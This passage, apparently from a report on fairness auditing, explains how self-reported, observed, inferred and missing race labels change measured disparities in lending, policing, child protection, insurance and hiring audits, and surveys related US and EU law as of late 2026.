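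A search might also explain the difference by prolonging the stop, which gives the officer longer to form an impression. The difference remained when Gera and Pierson controlled for the length of the stop in Arizona, the one state that records it. They can't rule out that deciding to search someone makes an officer more likely to see that person as Hispanic, but they think the perception more likely comes first because people judge race very quickly. The result also covers only drivers whose recorded race varied. These were 9% of drivers stopped more than once, even before the researchers narrowed the sample to white and Hispanic labels.

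This comparison would have been impossible in a dataset with one self-classified label per driver, because all of a driver's stops would be in the same group. The same problem can affect an algorithm that never receives a photograph, because training data that include searches and arrests are affected by how officers saw people.

### Why the gap does not always shrink

The formula fails if people's answers are related to the outcome other than through observed race. For example, applicants who tick "Black" may have less inherited wealth than other applicants whom the officers see the same way. If this raises their refusal rate by 5 points regardless of how the officers see them, the measured gap in the first column becomes 17 + 5 = 22 points, more than the effect of observed race alone. Whether the extra 5 points belong in the audit depends on how much the auditor wants to count as part of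 race.

With more than two groups, a mismatch can enlarge a gap even if the outcome depends on observed race alone. Suppose officers refuse 20% of applicants they see as White, 25% of those they see as Hispanic and 40% of those they see as Black. Of the people who tick "Hispanic", they see half as Hispanic, 30% as White and 20% as Black. The refusal rate for the box is

0.5 × 25% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 26.5%.

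If officers see everyone who ticks "White" as White, the audit finds a Hispanic–White gap of 6.5 points, although being seen as Hispanic adds only 5. The other 1.5 points come from people like Ana Reyes, who ticks "Hispanic" but whom a stranger takes for Black.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) study race labels that software infers. They derive a general rule that the average for each recorded group is a mixture of the true groups' averages, weighted by how many members of each true group received that label. They also prove that the spread between groups can't grow if errors balance for every pair of groups, so that, for instance, the expected number of Black people labeled White equals the expected number of White people labeled Black.

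### When people change their answer after the decision

Errors in the label can also create a gap where none existed. For example, a lender might reject 100 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, so the rejection rate is 10% in both. An auditor later asks everyone for their race, and 20 of the rejected members of B now classify themselves as A. If no one else's answer has changed, the auditor will measure a rejection rate of 11.8% for A (120 of 1,020) and 8.2% for B (80 of 980).

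| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the time of the decision | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) |
| At the time of the audit | 120 of 1,020 (11.8%) | 80 of 980 (8.2%) |

Suppose a lender rejects 100 of 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. If 20 of the rejected members of B are then counted in A, an audit finds a gap of 3.6 points in rejection rates, although the lender treated both groups identically. The reverse change can hide a real gap. If the lender had rejected 120 of 1,020 people in A and 80 of 980 in B, and 20 rejected members of A were then counted in B, the audit would find a rejection rate of 10% in both groups.

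The false gap arises because only rejected people changed their answer. If 2% of everyone in B had done so, whether or not the lender had rejected them, both rates would have stayed at 10%.

In the example, 20% of B's rejected members change their answer, far more than one would expect from most groups after a refused loan. Prison may have a larger effect, as the youth survey suggests for people with American Indian, Hispanic or multiracial backgrounds. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, connect such changes to labeling theory, the idea that people who have been through the courts may come to see themselves as the kind of person they associate with crime. Reclassification is therefore more likely to distort an audit of sentencing or parole than an audit of credit cards. The remedy in either case is to use answers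 people gave before the decision.

Labels that officials assign can also distort a measured disparity. Gera and Pierson cite research suggesting that police sometimes record minority drivers as white to conceal unequal treatment. If officers do this mainly with drivers they have searched, those searches count towards the white search rate and the gap looks smaller than it is.

### When observed race is the worse label

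Some harms don't depend on appearance. A court that sends its hearing reminders only in English will lose touch with defendants who read only Spanish, whatever the judge thinks they look like. An agency that closes its office on a reservation makes life harder for the people who live there, including those whom strangers take for White. In cases like these the formula works the other way round. If the outcome depends on identity or community, an auditor who uses observed race multiplies the true gap by

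P(S = 1 | O = 1) − P(S = 1 | O = 0).

American court records show how the choice of label could change a measured disparity. Finlay and colleagues linked court and prison records to Census Bureau data, most of which came from people themselves or their families. Of the defendants who were Hispanic in the Bureau's data, courts had recorded only 15 to 16% as Hispanic. But more than 94% of the people courts recorded as Hispanic were also Hispanic in the Bureau's data.

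Hispanic people made up about 13% of defendants, including about 94% of those the courts recorded as Hispanic and 11% of those they did not. If English-only reminders caused Hispanic defendants to miss hearings 20 percentage points more often than others, an auditor using the court's labels would measure a gap of about 20 × (0.94 − 0.11), or 17 points. That is fairly close to the true gap, but an auditor who used the same labels to count the people affected would find only about one in six of them.

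This calculation assumes that courts record a representative sample of Hispanic defendants. If clerks mostly notice ethnicity when someone needs an interpreter, the recorded group would miss more hearings than other Hispanic defendants, and the measured gap could exceed 20 points. The labels also depend on what agencies collect, as well as on perception. Five state prison systems, including Ohio's and Minnesota's, report no Hispanic prisoners because they don't collect ethnicity.

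Finlay and colleagues then used their linked records to re-estimate national imprisonment figures by race. They found that the official series may have understated the number of White prisoners in 2018 by 20% and of Black prisoners by 17%. Since the two corrections are similar, the ratio between Black and White imprisonment rates changes by only a few percent. The correction is much larger for American Indians and Alaska Natives, as the official series may have understated their imprisonment rate since 2010 by 46%.

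Part of that last figure could come from how the researchers resolved conflicting census records. When no answer was the most common across a person's records, they chose Hispanic first, then American Indian or Alaska Native, and White last. The rule is defensible, since small groups otherwise vanish from the data. It raises the American Indian count when a person's records are split between American Indian and White or Black, but lowers it when they are split between American Indian and Hispanic.

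### People who give no answer

The formulas so far assume that everyone has a label. American mortgage lenders must ask borrowers for their race, but more than 12% of borrowers don't give it, according to National Community Reinvestment Coalition figures reported by Fortune (2024). The coalition also found that 90% of the loans that lenders sell to third parties no longer include race data.

It is hard to know who declines to give their race or ethnicity. Applicants may leave the question blank because they expect discrimination, or because they find the question irrelevant or intrusive. Sometimes the person never had a real chance to answer. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), a study of intensive care patients in England, had no ethnic group for 111 of the 848 patients with linked hospital data. All of the patients were on ventilators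 and could not fill in a form.

Missing labels can also be concentrated in one group. Michigan's child protection hotline has no race on file for just under 10% of calls. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* that the state believes most of these calls concern Native American children. Once screeners establish that a child is Native American, which raises questions of jurisdiction, they don't enter further details about race. An auditor who drops the incomplete records would therefore drop most of the Native American children.

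Researchers handle missing race data in different ways. The coalition excludes mortgages without race data when it calculates each group's share of loans, which amounts to assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025), a study of more than 37 million applications, instead treats "race not provided" as a separate group. This shows how those applicants fare, but not how the gap between Black and White applicants would change if their race were known.

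A third approach is to calculate the largest and smallest gaps that the missing answers allow. In the invented figures below, 12% of applicants did not answer.

| | Applicants | Refused | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| Black | 280 | 84 | 30% |
| No answer | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Among people who answered, the gap is 15 points. If everyone who didn't answer is either Black or White, the gap with them included is between 4.1 and 22.6 points. It is largest if the 24 nonrespondents the lender refused are all Black and the 96 it approved are all White. The refusal rate is then 108 of 304 (35.5%) for Black applicants and 90 of 696 (12.9%) for White applicants. The gap is smallest if the 24 are all White and the 96 are all Black, when the Black rate is 84 of 376 (22.3%) and the White rate is 114 of 624 (18.3%).

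More generally, take a group with n labeled members, of whom the lender refused r. If the applicants without a label include a whom the lender approved and b whom it refused, the group's true refusal rate lies somewhere between

r / (n + a) and (r + b) / (n + b).

In this example the auditor can tell, without guessing anyone's race, that the lender refused Black applicants more often, but not how large the gap is. If the lender had refused only 56 of the 280 Black applicants (20%), the possible gaps would run from 13.4 points to minus 3.4, and the auditor could not tell which group was refused more often.

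These bounds are deliberately pessimistic. It is unlikely that every refused nonrespondent is Black and every approved one White, so an auditor who knows something about the nonrespondents can narrow the range. The extreme cases are still useful because they don't depend on a judgment about who the nonrespondents are, which the lender's lawyers could dispute.

Auditors need to know how people without labels fared, and published audits may not include this information. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The rule, as published in American Legal Publishing's edition of the city's code, excludes people of unknown race or sex from the required calculations but requires auditors to state how many there were. DCWP, the city agency responsible for the rule, also lists that number among the required contents, but not the selection rate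 for those people. In the example above, an outsider who knew only that there were 120 people without labels would have to allow for every possible mix of refusals and approvals, which would widen the range from 4.1–22.6 points to roughly 1–36.

### Audits that used more than one measure of race

Few researchers have audited the same system with two measures of race and reported both results. Those who have done so mostly studied human decisions or compared self-reported race with race inferred by software. Critics most need a direct comparison of self-classified and observed race for one algorithm, but this is the hardest evidence to find. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025), for example, uses observed race and skin tone but has no self-reports from the people in the photographs.

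Commercial audits seldom show how the choice of label changes a disparity, because they may not specify who assigned the labels. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results 2025* (2025), which covers Eightfold's hiring tool, reports scores by "declared" race. Applicants may have declared their own race, or the employers using the tool may have supplied it.

A study of child protection in Michigan comes closest to the comparison that critics need. For 220,832 investigations, Baron and colleagues had both the race recorded by the investigators' agency and the race families reported on school enrollment forms. They asked whether investigators place Black children in foster care more often than White children who face the same risk at home. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed, so they relied on cases going to investigators in rotation. Some investigators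 leave nearly all children at home, and their cases show how often children in general come to further harm if left there.

Among children who would face further maltreatment at home, the gap in placement by self-reported race was 8.3 percentage points. Baron and colleagues attribute 6.2 of those points to children whose recorded race matched their family's answer, and 2.0 points, about 24% of the total, to children investigators had coded as multiracial or some other race. Researchers who have only the agency's labels usually exclude these children from their analysis. Investigators misclassified just 8 to 9% of Black and White children, according to the published version, so a small group accounts for a large part of the gap.

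An auditor with only the agency's labels would probably see a gap of about 7 points rather than 6.2, because the 6.2 is scaled down to reflect the share of children with matching labels. The estimates are also imprecise. The 8.3-point estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, though the 2.0-point estimate is less uncertain.

There is little sign that investigators changed labels to hide discrimination. If they had, the misclassified Black children would likely have been those in the riskiest homes, but they were slightly less at risk than other Black children. The agency's labels also mix reported and observed race, because the agency often starts with what a family reported when it applied for state benefits, and investigators can then change it. Labels based only on investigators' impressions might differ more from the families' answers.

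In Michigan, self-reported race showed more disparity than the label that came partly from officials. This is evidence against the assumption that observed race will always expose more discrimination. It is consistent with the attenuation formula, which applies when treatment depends on observed race and the label is self-classified.

Using inferred race can make a measured disparity larger or smaller. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied approvals of small-business loans in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*. The gap they measured was about two-fifths smaller when they inferred race from surname and address than when they estimated it from images. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports gaps of 1.4 percentage points with surnames and addresses and 2.3 with images, for applications to the online marketplace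 Lendio between 2017 and 2019.

Xin and colleagues found the opposite for Black drivers' car insurance. They linked the self-reported race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average premiums for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. They then repeated the comparison with race inferred from first name, surname and address. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group would pay than White voters. The middle column shows what the mixture rule predicts if label errors only blend the groups.

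| | Self-reported race | Predicted from blending alone | Inferred race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The measured Black–White gap rose by 29% under the software's labels, although mixing the two groups should by itself have cut it by about a third. Of the voters whom the software labeled Black, 74% described themselves as Black and 22% as White, and 11% of those it labeled White described themselves as Black. The gap likely rose because the software and the insurers both use the address. A White voter in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely to be labeled Black, and if premiums there are high, that voter's premium raises the average for voters labeled Black.

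Controlling for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment brought the two measures together for Hispanic voters ($1.08 and $1.14) and Asian voters ($1.18 with both), but they still differed for Black voters ($1.74 and $2.27). The amounts are small, and they reflect where people live rather than any insurer's view of their race. But the study shows that an auditor can't assume a flawed label will understate the disparity.

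### What a fairness correction would equalize

Developers often use race labels to correct a system as well as to test it. A correction equalizes outcomes between the labeled groups, so if treatment depends on something other than the label, much of the original disparity can remain.

In the case where applicants' answers poorly match how they are perceived, 1,000 applicants ticked "Hispanic" and 1,000 didn't. The lender removes the 7.8-point gap in refusal rates between the two groups by lowering the rate by 7.8 points for everyone who ticked the box.

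| Applicants | Number | Refused before | Refused after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticked Hispanic, seen as Hispanic | 400 | 40.0% | 32.2% |
| Ticked Hispanic, not seen as Hispanic | 600 | 20.0% | 12.2% |
| Did not tick Hispanic, seen as Hispanic | 10 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Did not tick Hispanic, not seen as Hispanic | 990 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

An audit by self-classification now finds no gap, since the refusal rate is 20.2% for both answers. The gap by observed race is still about 15 points. Most of the benefit went to 600 people whom the officers had never treated worse than anyone else, while the 10 people whom officers saw as Hispanic but who ticked another box did not benefit. If the lender had instead lowered the refusal rate to 20% for everyone seen as Hispanic, both gaps would have closed, because in this example the refusal rate is the same for people whom officers see the same way,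 whichever box they ticked.

The correction can have a worse effect in the reclassification example. The lender had rejected 10% of each group, and the 3.6-point gap appeared only because people changed their answers. If the lender responds by relaxing its standards for group A, it starts treating the two groups differently.

Many methods use the label only to train the model and don't require new applicants' race. The model then has to reach equal averages through other inputs, such as neighborhood or type of job, which benefits people whose inputs resemble the labeled group's. Greenwald and colleagues find that the choice of label would affect who gains in small-business lending, where regulators check lenders using race inferred from surname and address. Regulating by self-identified race instead would increase lending to Black borrowers and shift lending toward affluent areas, because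 errors in the inferred race are related to people's economic circumstances.

Another kind of correction sets a different threshold for each race. Baron and colleagues calculate that Michigan's investigators could eliminate the unwarranted gap in their own decisions by lowering the predicted-risk threshold for removing White children by about 4%. Lowering it by another 2% would also make up for unequal decisions by the hotline's staff. Someone would have to decide which threshold applies to each child, and for the 8 to 9% of Black and White children whose recorded race differs from their family's answer, that would depend on whether they used the agency's label or the school form.

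## Whether to audit with imperfect labels when nothing else is available

Researchers in Michigan had two race labels for each child, but many auditors have none. They can estimate race with software, ask people for it and accept that few will answer, or not test for racial disparities. Supporters of testing argue that ignoring race does not stop a system from treating racial groups unequally, that nobody can prove or correct a disparity without measuring it, and that discrimination law relies on the usual categories. They add that even a rough measure can show which group does worse. Critics of race labels have responses of varying strength to each of these arguments.

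### The argument against color-blind auditing

A color-blind lender keeps race out of both its model and its records. Suppose the model refuses 30% of applicants from one neighborhood and 10% from another. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants live in the first neighborhood, the model refuses 26% of Black applicants and 14% of White applicants. This gap arises even though the model doesn't use race, and the lender can't see it because its records don't include race. If equal numbers of Black and White people apply, the lender sees only that it refuses 20% of applicants overall.

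Watson-Daniels (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* that researchers often reason in ways that make such gaps seem acceptable. The paper draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who described four common ways of justifying racial inequality without appealing to biology. In the lender's case, someone might say that applying the same rules to everyone is fair by definition, that people naturally live among others like themselves, that the refused applicants come from a culture that doesn't value saving, or that discrimination no longer affects people much. All four leave out the housing discrimination that helped create the two neighborhoods.

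This may explain why color-blind policies appeal to people, but it doesn't show that the lender's 12-point gap is unjust. Applicants from the first neighborhood may default more often. People disagree about whether that would justify the gap, but they can't debate this without knowing that the gap exists.

Critics of race labels mostly agree that color-blind systems can discriminate, but they deny that more data is always the remedy. *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, a white paper from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, gives the example of risk scores for pretrial detention, which can keep people in jail because of things outside their control. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased, which the white paper argues distracts from whether courts should use them at all. This is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as an endorsement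 of using the system. The argument is weaker for lending, because lenders will go on choosing borrowers by some method, and that method can be more or less fair.

Another argument for testing is that discrimination is hard to prove without it. A refused applicant sees one decision and can't tell whether the lender refuses similar White applicants less often. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, says that detecting bias usually requires some kind of demographic data because it depends on comparing groups. Finding out whether a correction worked also depends on comparing them.

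Critics can reply that measuring a gap doesn't oblige anyone to close it, and that there are other ways to look for discrimination. Bogen describes several that don't require race labels for real people. Testers can send a résumé scanner fictional applicants with different names, compare results between ZIP codes, or interview the people a system affects. These methods may be enough to show that something is wrong. But fictional résumés can't show how many real applicants lost out on a job, and comparing ZIP codes misses unequal treatment of people within the same ZIP code.

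The third argument is legal. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a hiring selection rate below 80% of another group's suggests a problem. If a hiring tool selects 30% of White applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, and the employer may have to explain it. An auditor who let applicants describe their race in their own words would have to sort the answers into the legal categories before making this comparison.

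An applicant needs a claim that a court will recognize, and Benthall and Haynes's complaint that civil rights law took over the categories of segregation doesn't help with that. A better reply is that the legal argument for auditing with these labels depends on current law, and American law on racial disparities has changed a great deal since 2025.

### Why companies lacked race data

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organizations who worked on algorithmic fairness or on the rules around demographic data. Most worked for technology companies, and 80% were in the United States. Almost all said the lack of demographic data was a major barrier. One product manager at a social media company said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" Companies that collected their own data nearly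 always had age and gender, but few outside employment, health care and parts of finance had race, so most didn't test for racial bias.

The interviewees gave several reasons:

- **Privacy law.** The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives race extra protection that it does not give age or gender. Few interviewees thought it banned collection entirely, but legal teams preferred to avoid the risk, even at American companies.
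- **Liability.** A company that found a disparity and had no plan to fix it could be creating evidence for a future lawsuit.
- **Public suspicion.** Users already distrusted technology companies with their data. When one platform asked users whether they would share more about themselves, some wanted to know what it would then stop showing them.
- **Cost.** Managers wanted fairness work to improve business results, and some dropped it when it didn't.

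At some banks, a compliance team with access to estimated race tested each finished model and sent it back if it failed. The engineers never saw the race data, which made it harder for them to game the test but also harder to learn what was wrong with the model. One consultant who had no access to a client's data worked with the client's staff to diagram how discrimination might arise, and used the diagrams to suggest where to look for it.

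Andrus and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts, mailing lists, LinkedIn searches and referrals, so the interviews can't show how common each obstacle was. The researchers also don't conclude that companies should simply collect more data. Many interviewees worried about consent and about whether a private company should be guessing anyone's race.

Since then, estimating race has become much more common, at least in research. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) found in *Imputing Race* that citations to the best-known method more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. Insurance regulators have also begun to accept estimates. Xin and colleagues point to a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter in New York, both of which allow for inferred race when insurers have no direct information. But voluntary answers remain scarce. *Productionized Fairness Measurement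 Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study disparities in care. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but its regulations generally bar them from asking applicants their race unless the loan is a mortgage. This is largely why BISG is used in finance. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) explains that the restriction was meant to stop malicious lenders from discriminating on purpose, but it also stopped well-meaning ones from checking their own decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) therefore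 used estimated race in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, and in several later cases. Critics questioned whether such estimates could support cases with large financial consequences.

BISG starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where a person lives. Writing r for race, s for surname and g for the area, Bayes's rule gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

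where the sum runs over all the racial groups r′. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in the area. Both usually come from census tables.

In an invented example, 50% of people with a certain surname are White, 40% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. One person with that surname lives in a ZIP code that is home to 2 of every 100,000 White Americans, 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 others.

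| | White | Black | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people with the surname | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Residents of the ZIP code per 100,000 of the group | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Product | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| Estimated probability | 10.6% | 85.1% | 4.3% |

The surname alone suggested that this person was more likely to be White, but the address makes it much more likely that they are Black. If they moved to a suburb that is home to 10 of every 100,000 White Americans, 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans, and still 4 of every 100,000 others, the estimate would be 86% White and 7% Black.

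The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, for example because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2024) tested a version that also used party registration on voters who had reported their own race. It misclassified 15.1% of voters in Florida and 15.4% in North Carolina, and the error rate varied widely between racial groups. Surnames are more informative for Hispanic and Asian people, while addresses are more informative for Black people, because Black and White Americans are more segregated from each other than other groups are.

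BISG predicts which census category a person would choose, so critics' objections to those categories also apply to its estimates. LinkedIn's version uses 2010 census tables and six exclusive groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiple races. A man with Egyptian parents will probably come out as mostly White. Ana Reyes, the Dominican New Yorker, will come out as mostly Hispanic, and the estimate can't record that strangers take her for Black. The software also adds errors of its own.

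### From probabilities to a measured gap

An auditor who has these probabilities must still decide how to use them. Suppose 2,000 people in one ZIP code apply for loans. Half have surnames that give them an 80% chance of being Black, and the other half a 20% chance. The probabilities are exactly right, so 800 people in the first half are Black and 200 in the second. The lender refuses 40% of Black applicants and 20% of everyone else, whatever their surname. It therefore refuses 36% of the first half and 24% of the second.

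| How the auditor uses the probabilities | Refusal rate, Black | Refusal rate, others | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rates, which the auditor can't see | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 points |
| Gives everyone the likelier label | 36.0% | 24.0% | 12.0 points |
| Counts each person partly in both groups | 33.6% | 26.4% | 7.2 points |

Both methods understate the gap, and a larger sample wouldn't help. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that when an auditor gives everyone the likeliest label, the estimate converges on the average for people whom the software labels Black, which can differ from the average for people who are Black. Counting each person partly in each group, instead of assigning one label, does worse here. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, partial counting understates a gap whenever errors in the estimated race are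 related to the outcome. Assigning labels by a cutoff can overstate or understate the gap, depending on the cutoff.

An auditor can recover the right answer in this example. The share of applicants who are Black is 60 percentage points higher in the first half than in the second, and the refusal rate is 12 points higher. If surnames are related to refusals only through race, the gap in refusal rates between Black applicants and others must be 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. A newer method, BIRDiE, relies on the same assumption, but its calculations are more elaborate and account for location.

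Without that assumption, all the refusals in the first half might have gone to Black applicants, along with as many as possible in the second, and Black applicants would do worse by 52 points. Or the refusals might have gone to the others wherever possible, and Black applicants would do better by 28 points. Even perfectly accurate probabilities don't establish which group does worse unless the auditor also assumes something about how the lender treats people of the same race with different surnames.

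### Does a rough measure at least get the direction right?

Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) wrote *Imperfect Inferences* to answer critics who called racial inferences inaccurate, objected to the categories, or feared that demographic data would encourage small changes to algorithms when more radical ones were needed. They tested inferences on data from Uber users who had reported their own race and agreed to share it for research. According to Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, the main finding was that the inferences reliably showed which group did worse, which they consider good news for auditors.

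This is a strong reply to the first objection. A company that wants to know whether Black riders get worse service may not need the exact size of the gap before it investigates. On the objection to the categories themselves, Osoba and colleagues quote Rieke and colleagues as saying that "race-based inequality has shaped society and institutions in ways that are undeniably real". Most of the critics would agree, but could still object that the test treats self-reported race as the truth. If drivers respond to how riders look, software that matched every rider's own answer would still not measure what drivers respond to. A test of accuracy also can't show what a company will do with the result.

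Later evidence makes the finding about direction look less general. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared seven methods on 267,212 loans to borrowers who had reported their own race. The loans came from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent to American small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers measured how often each group borrowed from financial technology companies instead of other lenders, then checked whether each method reproduced the differences between groups.

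BIFSG, a version of BISG that adds first names, overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40%, while NamePrism, which classifies people by name alone, understated it by about 30%. BIFSG also reversed the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers, and three methods, including BISG, reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The reversals that Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez describe were all between minority groups, so they don't undermine the common comparison of Black and White borrowers.

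Several methods can agree on the direction of a gap and all be wrong, as three were when they reversed the gap for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Those methods all use names and location, so they can easily share the same errors. A small survey that asks people their race would be a better check, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't.

BIRDiE came within a few percentage points of the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic borrowers but did worse when a comparison involved Asian borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez think this is because the Asian category is so broad. Asian surnames are closely tied to country of origin, and economic outcomes vary widely by origin, so surnames can be related to borrowing even among people of the same official race. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* points out that the broad category can hide disadvantaged groups such as the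 Hmong. Here it also undermines the method meant to correct for errors in estimated race.

Every method that labeled individuals also overcounted White business owners and undercounted Black ones. NamePrism was the worst, estimating the Black share at 3% when it was 24%. A method can do well at one task and badly at another, so high accuracy in labeling individuals is not a good reason to trust the gap it measures.

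Estimates are even riskier when developers use them to change decisions. Ghosh (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, advises against using inferred demographic data in algorithms that adjust rankings for fairness unless the inferences are extremely accurate. An audit averages over thousands of people, but a wrong label in a ranking can move a particular person down the list.

### LinkedIn's encrypted audits

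LinkedIn has built a system that measures racial disparities without giving any member a race label. Osoba and colleagues first tried to correct LinkedIn's voluntary survey statistically for differences between members who answered and those who didn't. This gave the right direction for disparities but did not reliably estimate their size. They then used BISG, supplemented by the survey.

Two teams at the company hold different data. The testing team prepares race probabilities, and the product team has the results of the algorithm under test. An audit runs roughly as follows:

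1. The testing team calculates BISG probabilities for each member. It also adds noise to the survey answers, so that nobody can be certain what a particular member said.
2. Each team scrambles the member IDs with its own secret key, and then scrambles the other team's IDs as well. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match their records without revealing who is in them.
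3. The product team encrypts its results in a way that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers. The testing team uses this to calculate totals for each racial group, without being able to read any individual's result.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals. Both teams delete their data on individual members.

The noise comes from a technique called randomized response. With k categories, the system keeps a member's true answer with probability

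e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1),

and otherwise replaces it with another category at random. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. LinkedIn uses six categories and ε = 4.5, so it keeps about 94.7% of answers and changes the other 5.3%.

This design addresses several concerns that practitioners raised in interviews with Andrus and colleagues. Some practitioners thought that estimating race for a group might be more acceptable than classifying individuals. The design also reduces the risk that someone will misuse a stored list of members' races. But Osoba and colleagues estimate that testing such a system costs at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one team.

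They audited two ranking algorithms and found no statistically significant disparity in either. The first ranks members, and they checked whether it tended to place people above others who later proved more relevant. They combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group because this test needs many neighboring pairs from each combination of groups. The second recommends items to members, and they compared the quality of its recommendations across all six categories.

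These results are only weak evidence that the algorithms are fair. Many members have surnames and addresses that fit several groups, and Osoba and colleagues warn that including such people pulls measured disparities toward zero. The published margins of error don't account for uncertainty about members' race. The combined group could also hide opposite errors, for example if the algorithm ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high.

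The threshold for finding a problem is also high. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. Suppose two groups have independent average scores of 0.50 and 0.53, each with a margin of error of 0.02. The intervals overlap, but the difference of 0.03 is larger than its own margin of error, about 0.028, and would count as significant in an ordinary test.

Osoba and colleagues checked the encryption on artificial data, and it reproduced the known answers to within 0.0003. This shows that the system calculates correctly, but the test didn't measure the quality of the race estimates. Their main achievement is showing that a large company can run such audits without keeping a file of its members' races. It would be more informative to run the same audit on members who answered the survey, once with their own answers and once with BISG, and publish both gaps.

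### The law in late 2026

New York City's audits of hiring tools use the racial categories from the EEO-1, a form that large employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The categories are Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. Auditors must compare selection rates or scores across these groups, and across combinations of race and sex. There is no Middle Eastern or North African category, and everyone who reports Hispanic origin goes into the Hispanic group regardless of race. An auditor who agrees with the critics can add other groups but can't leave out the required comparisons.

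In Europe, the main legal question is whether companies may hold the data at all. The GDPR prohibits them from processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

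A company that has permission to process the data must still decide which categories to use. Osoba and colleagues note that the relevant divisions vary across Europe and include migration status, religion, Roma descent and African descent. In France, which has no official racial statistics, some researchers use parents' country of origin as a substitute. Auditors there can't copy the American method, which starts from census tables of race by surname, because France has no such tables.

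The US federal government has been abandoning **disparate-impact liability**, under which a policy that disproportionately harms one group without good reason can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its disparate-impact rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the department will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

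In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Department of Health and Human Services has also removed the standard from its civil rights rules (KFF, 2026, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*).

The CFPB, which once used BISG to bring cases against car lenders, has removed disparate-impact liability from its fair-lending rules. It has also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and prohibited some types of lending programs that address racial disparities. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on October 29, 2026, according to a press release from one of the groups representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).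 It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

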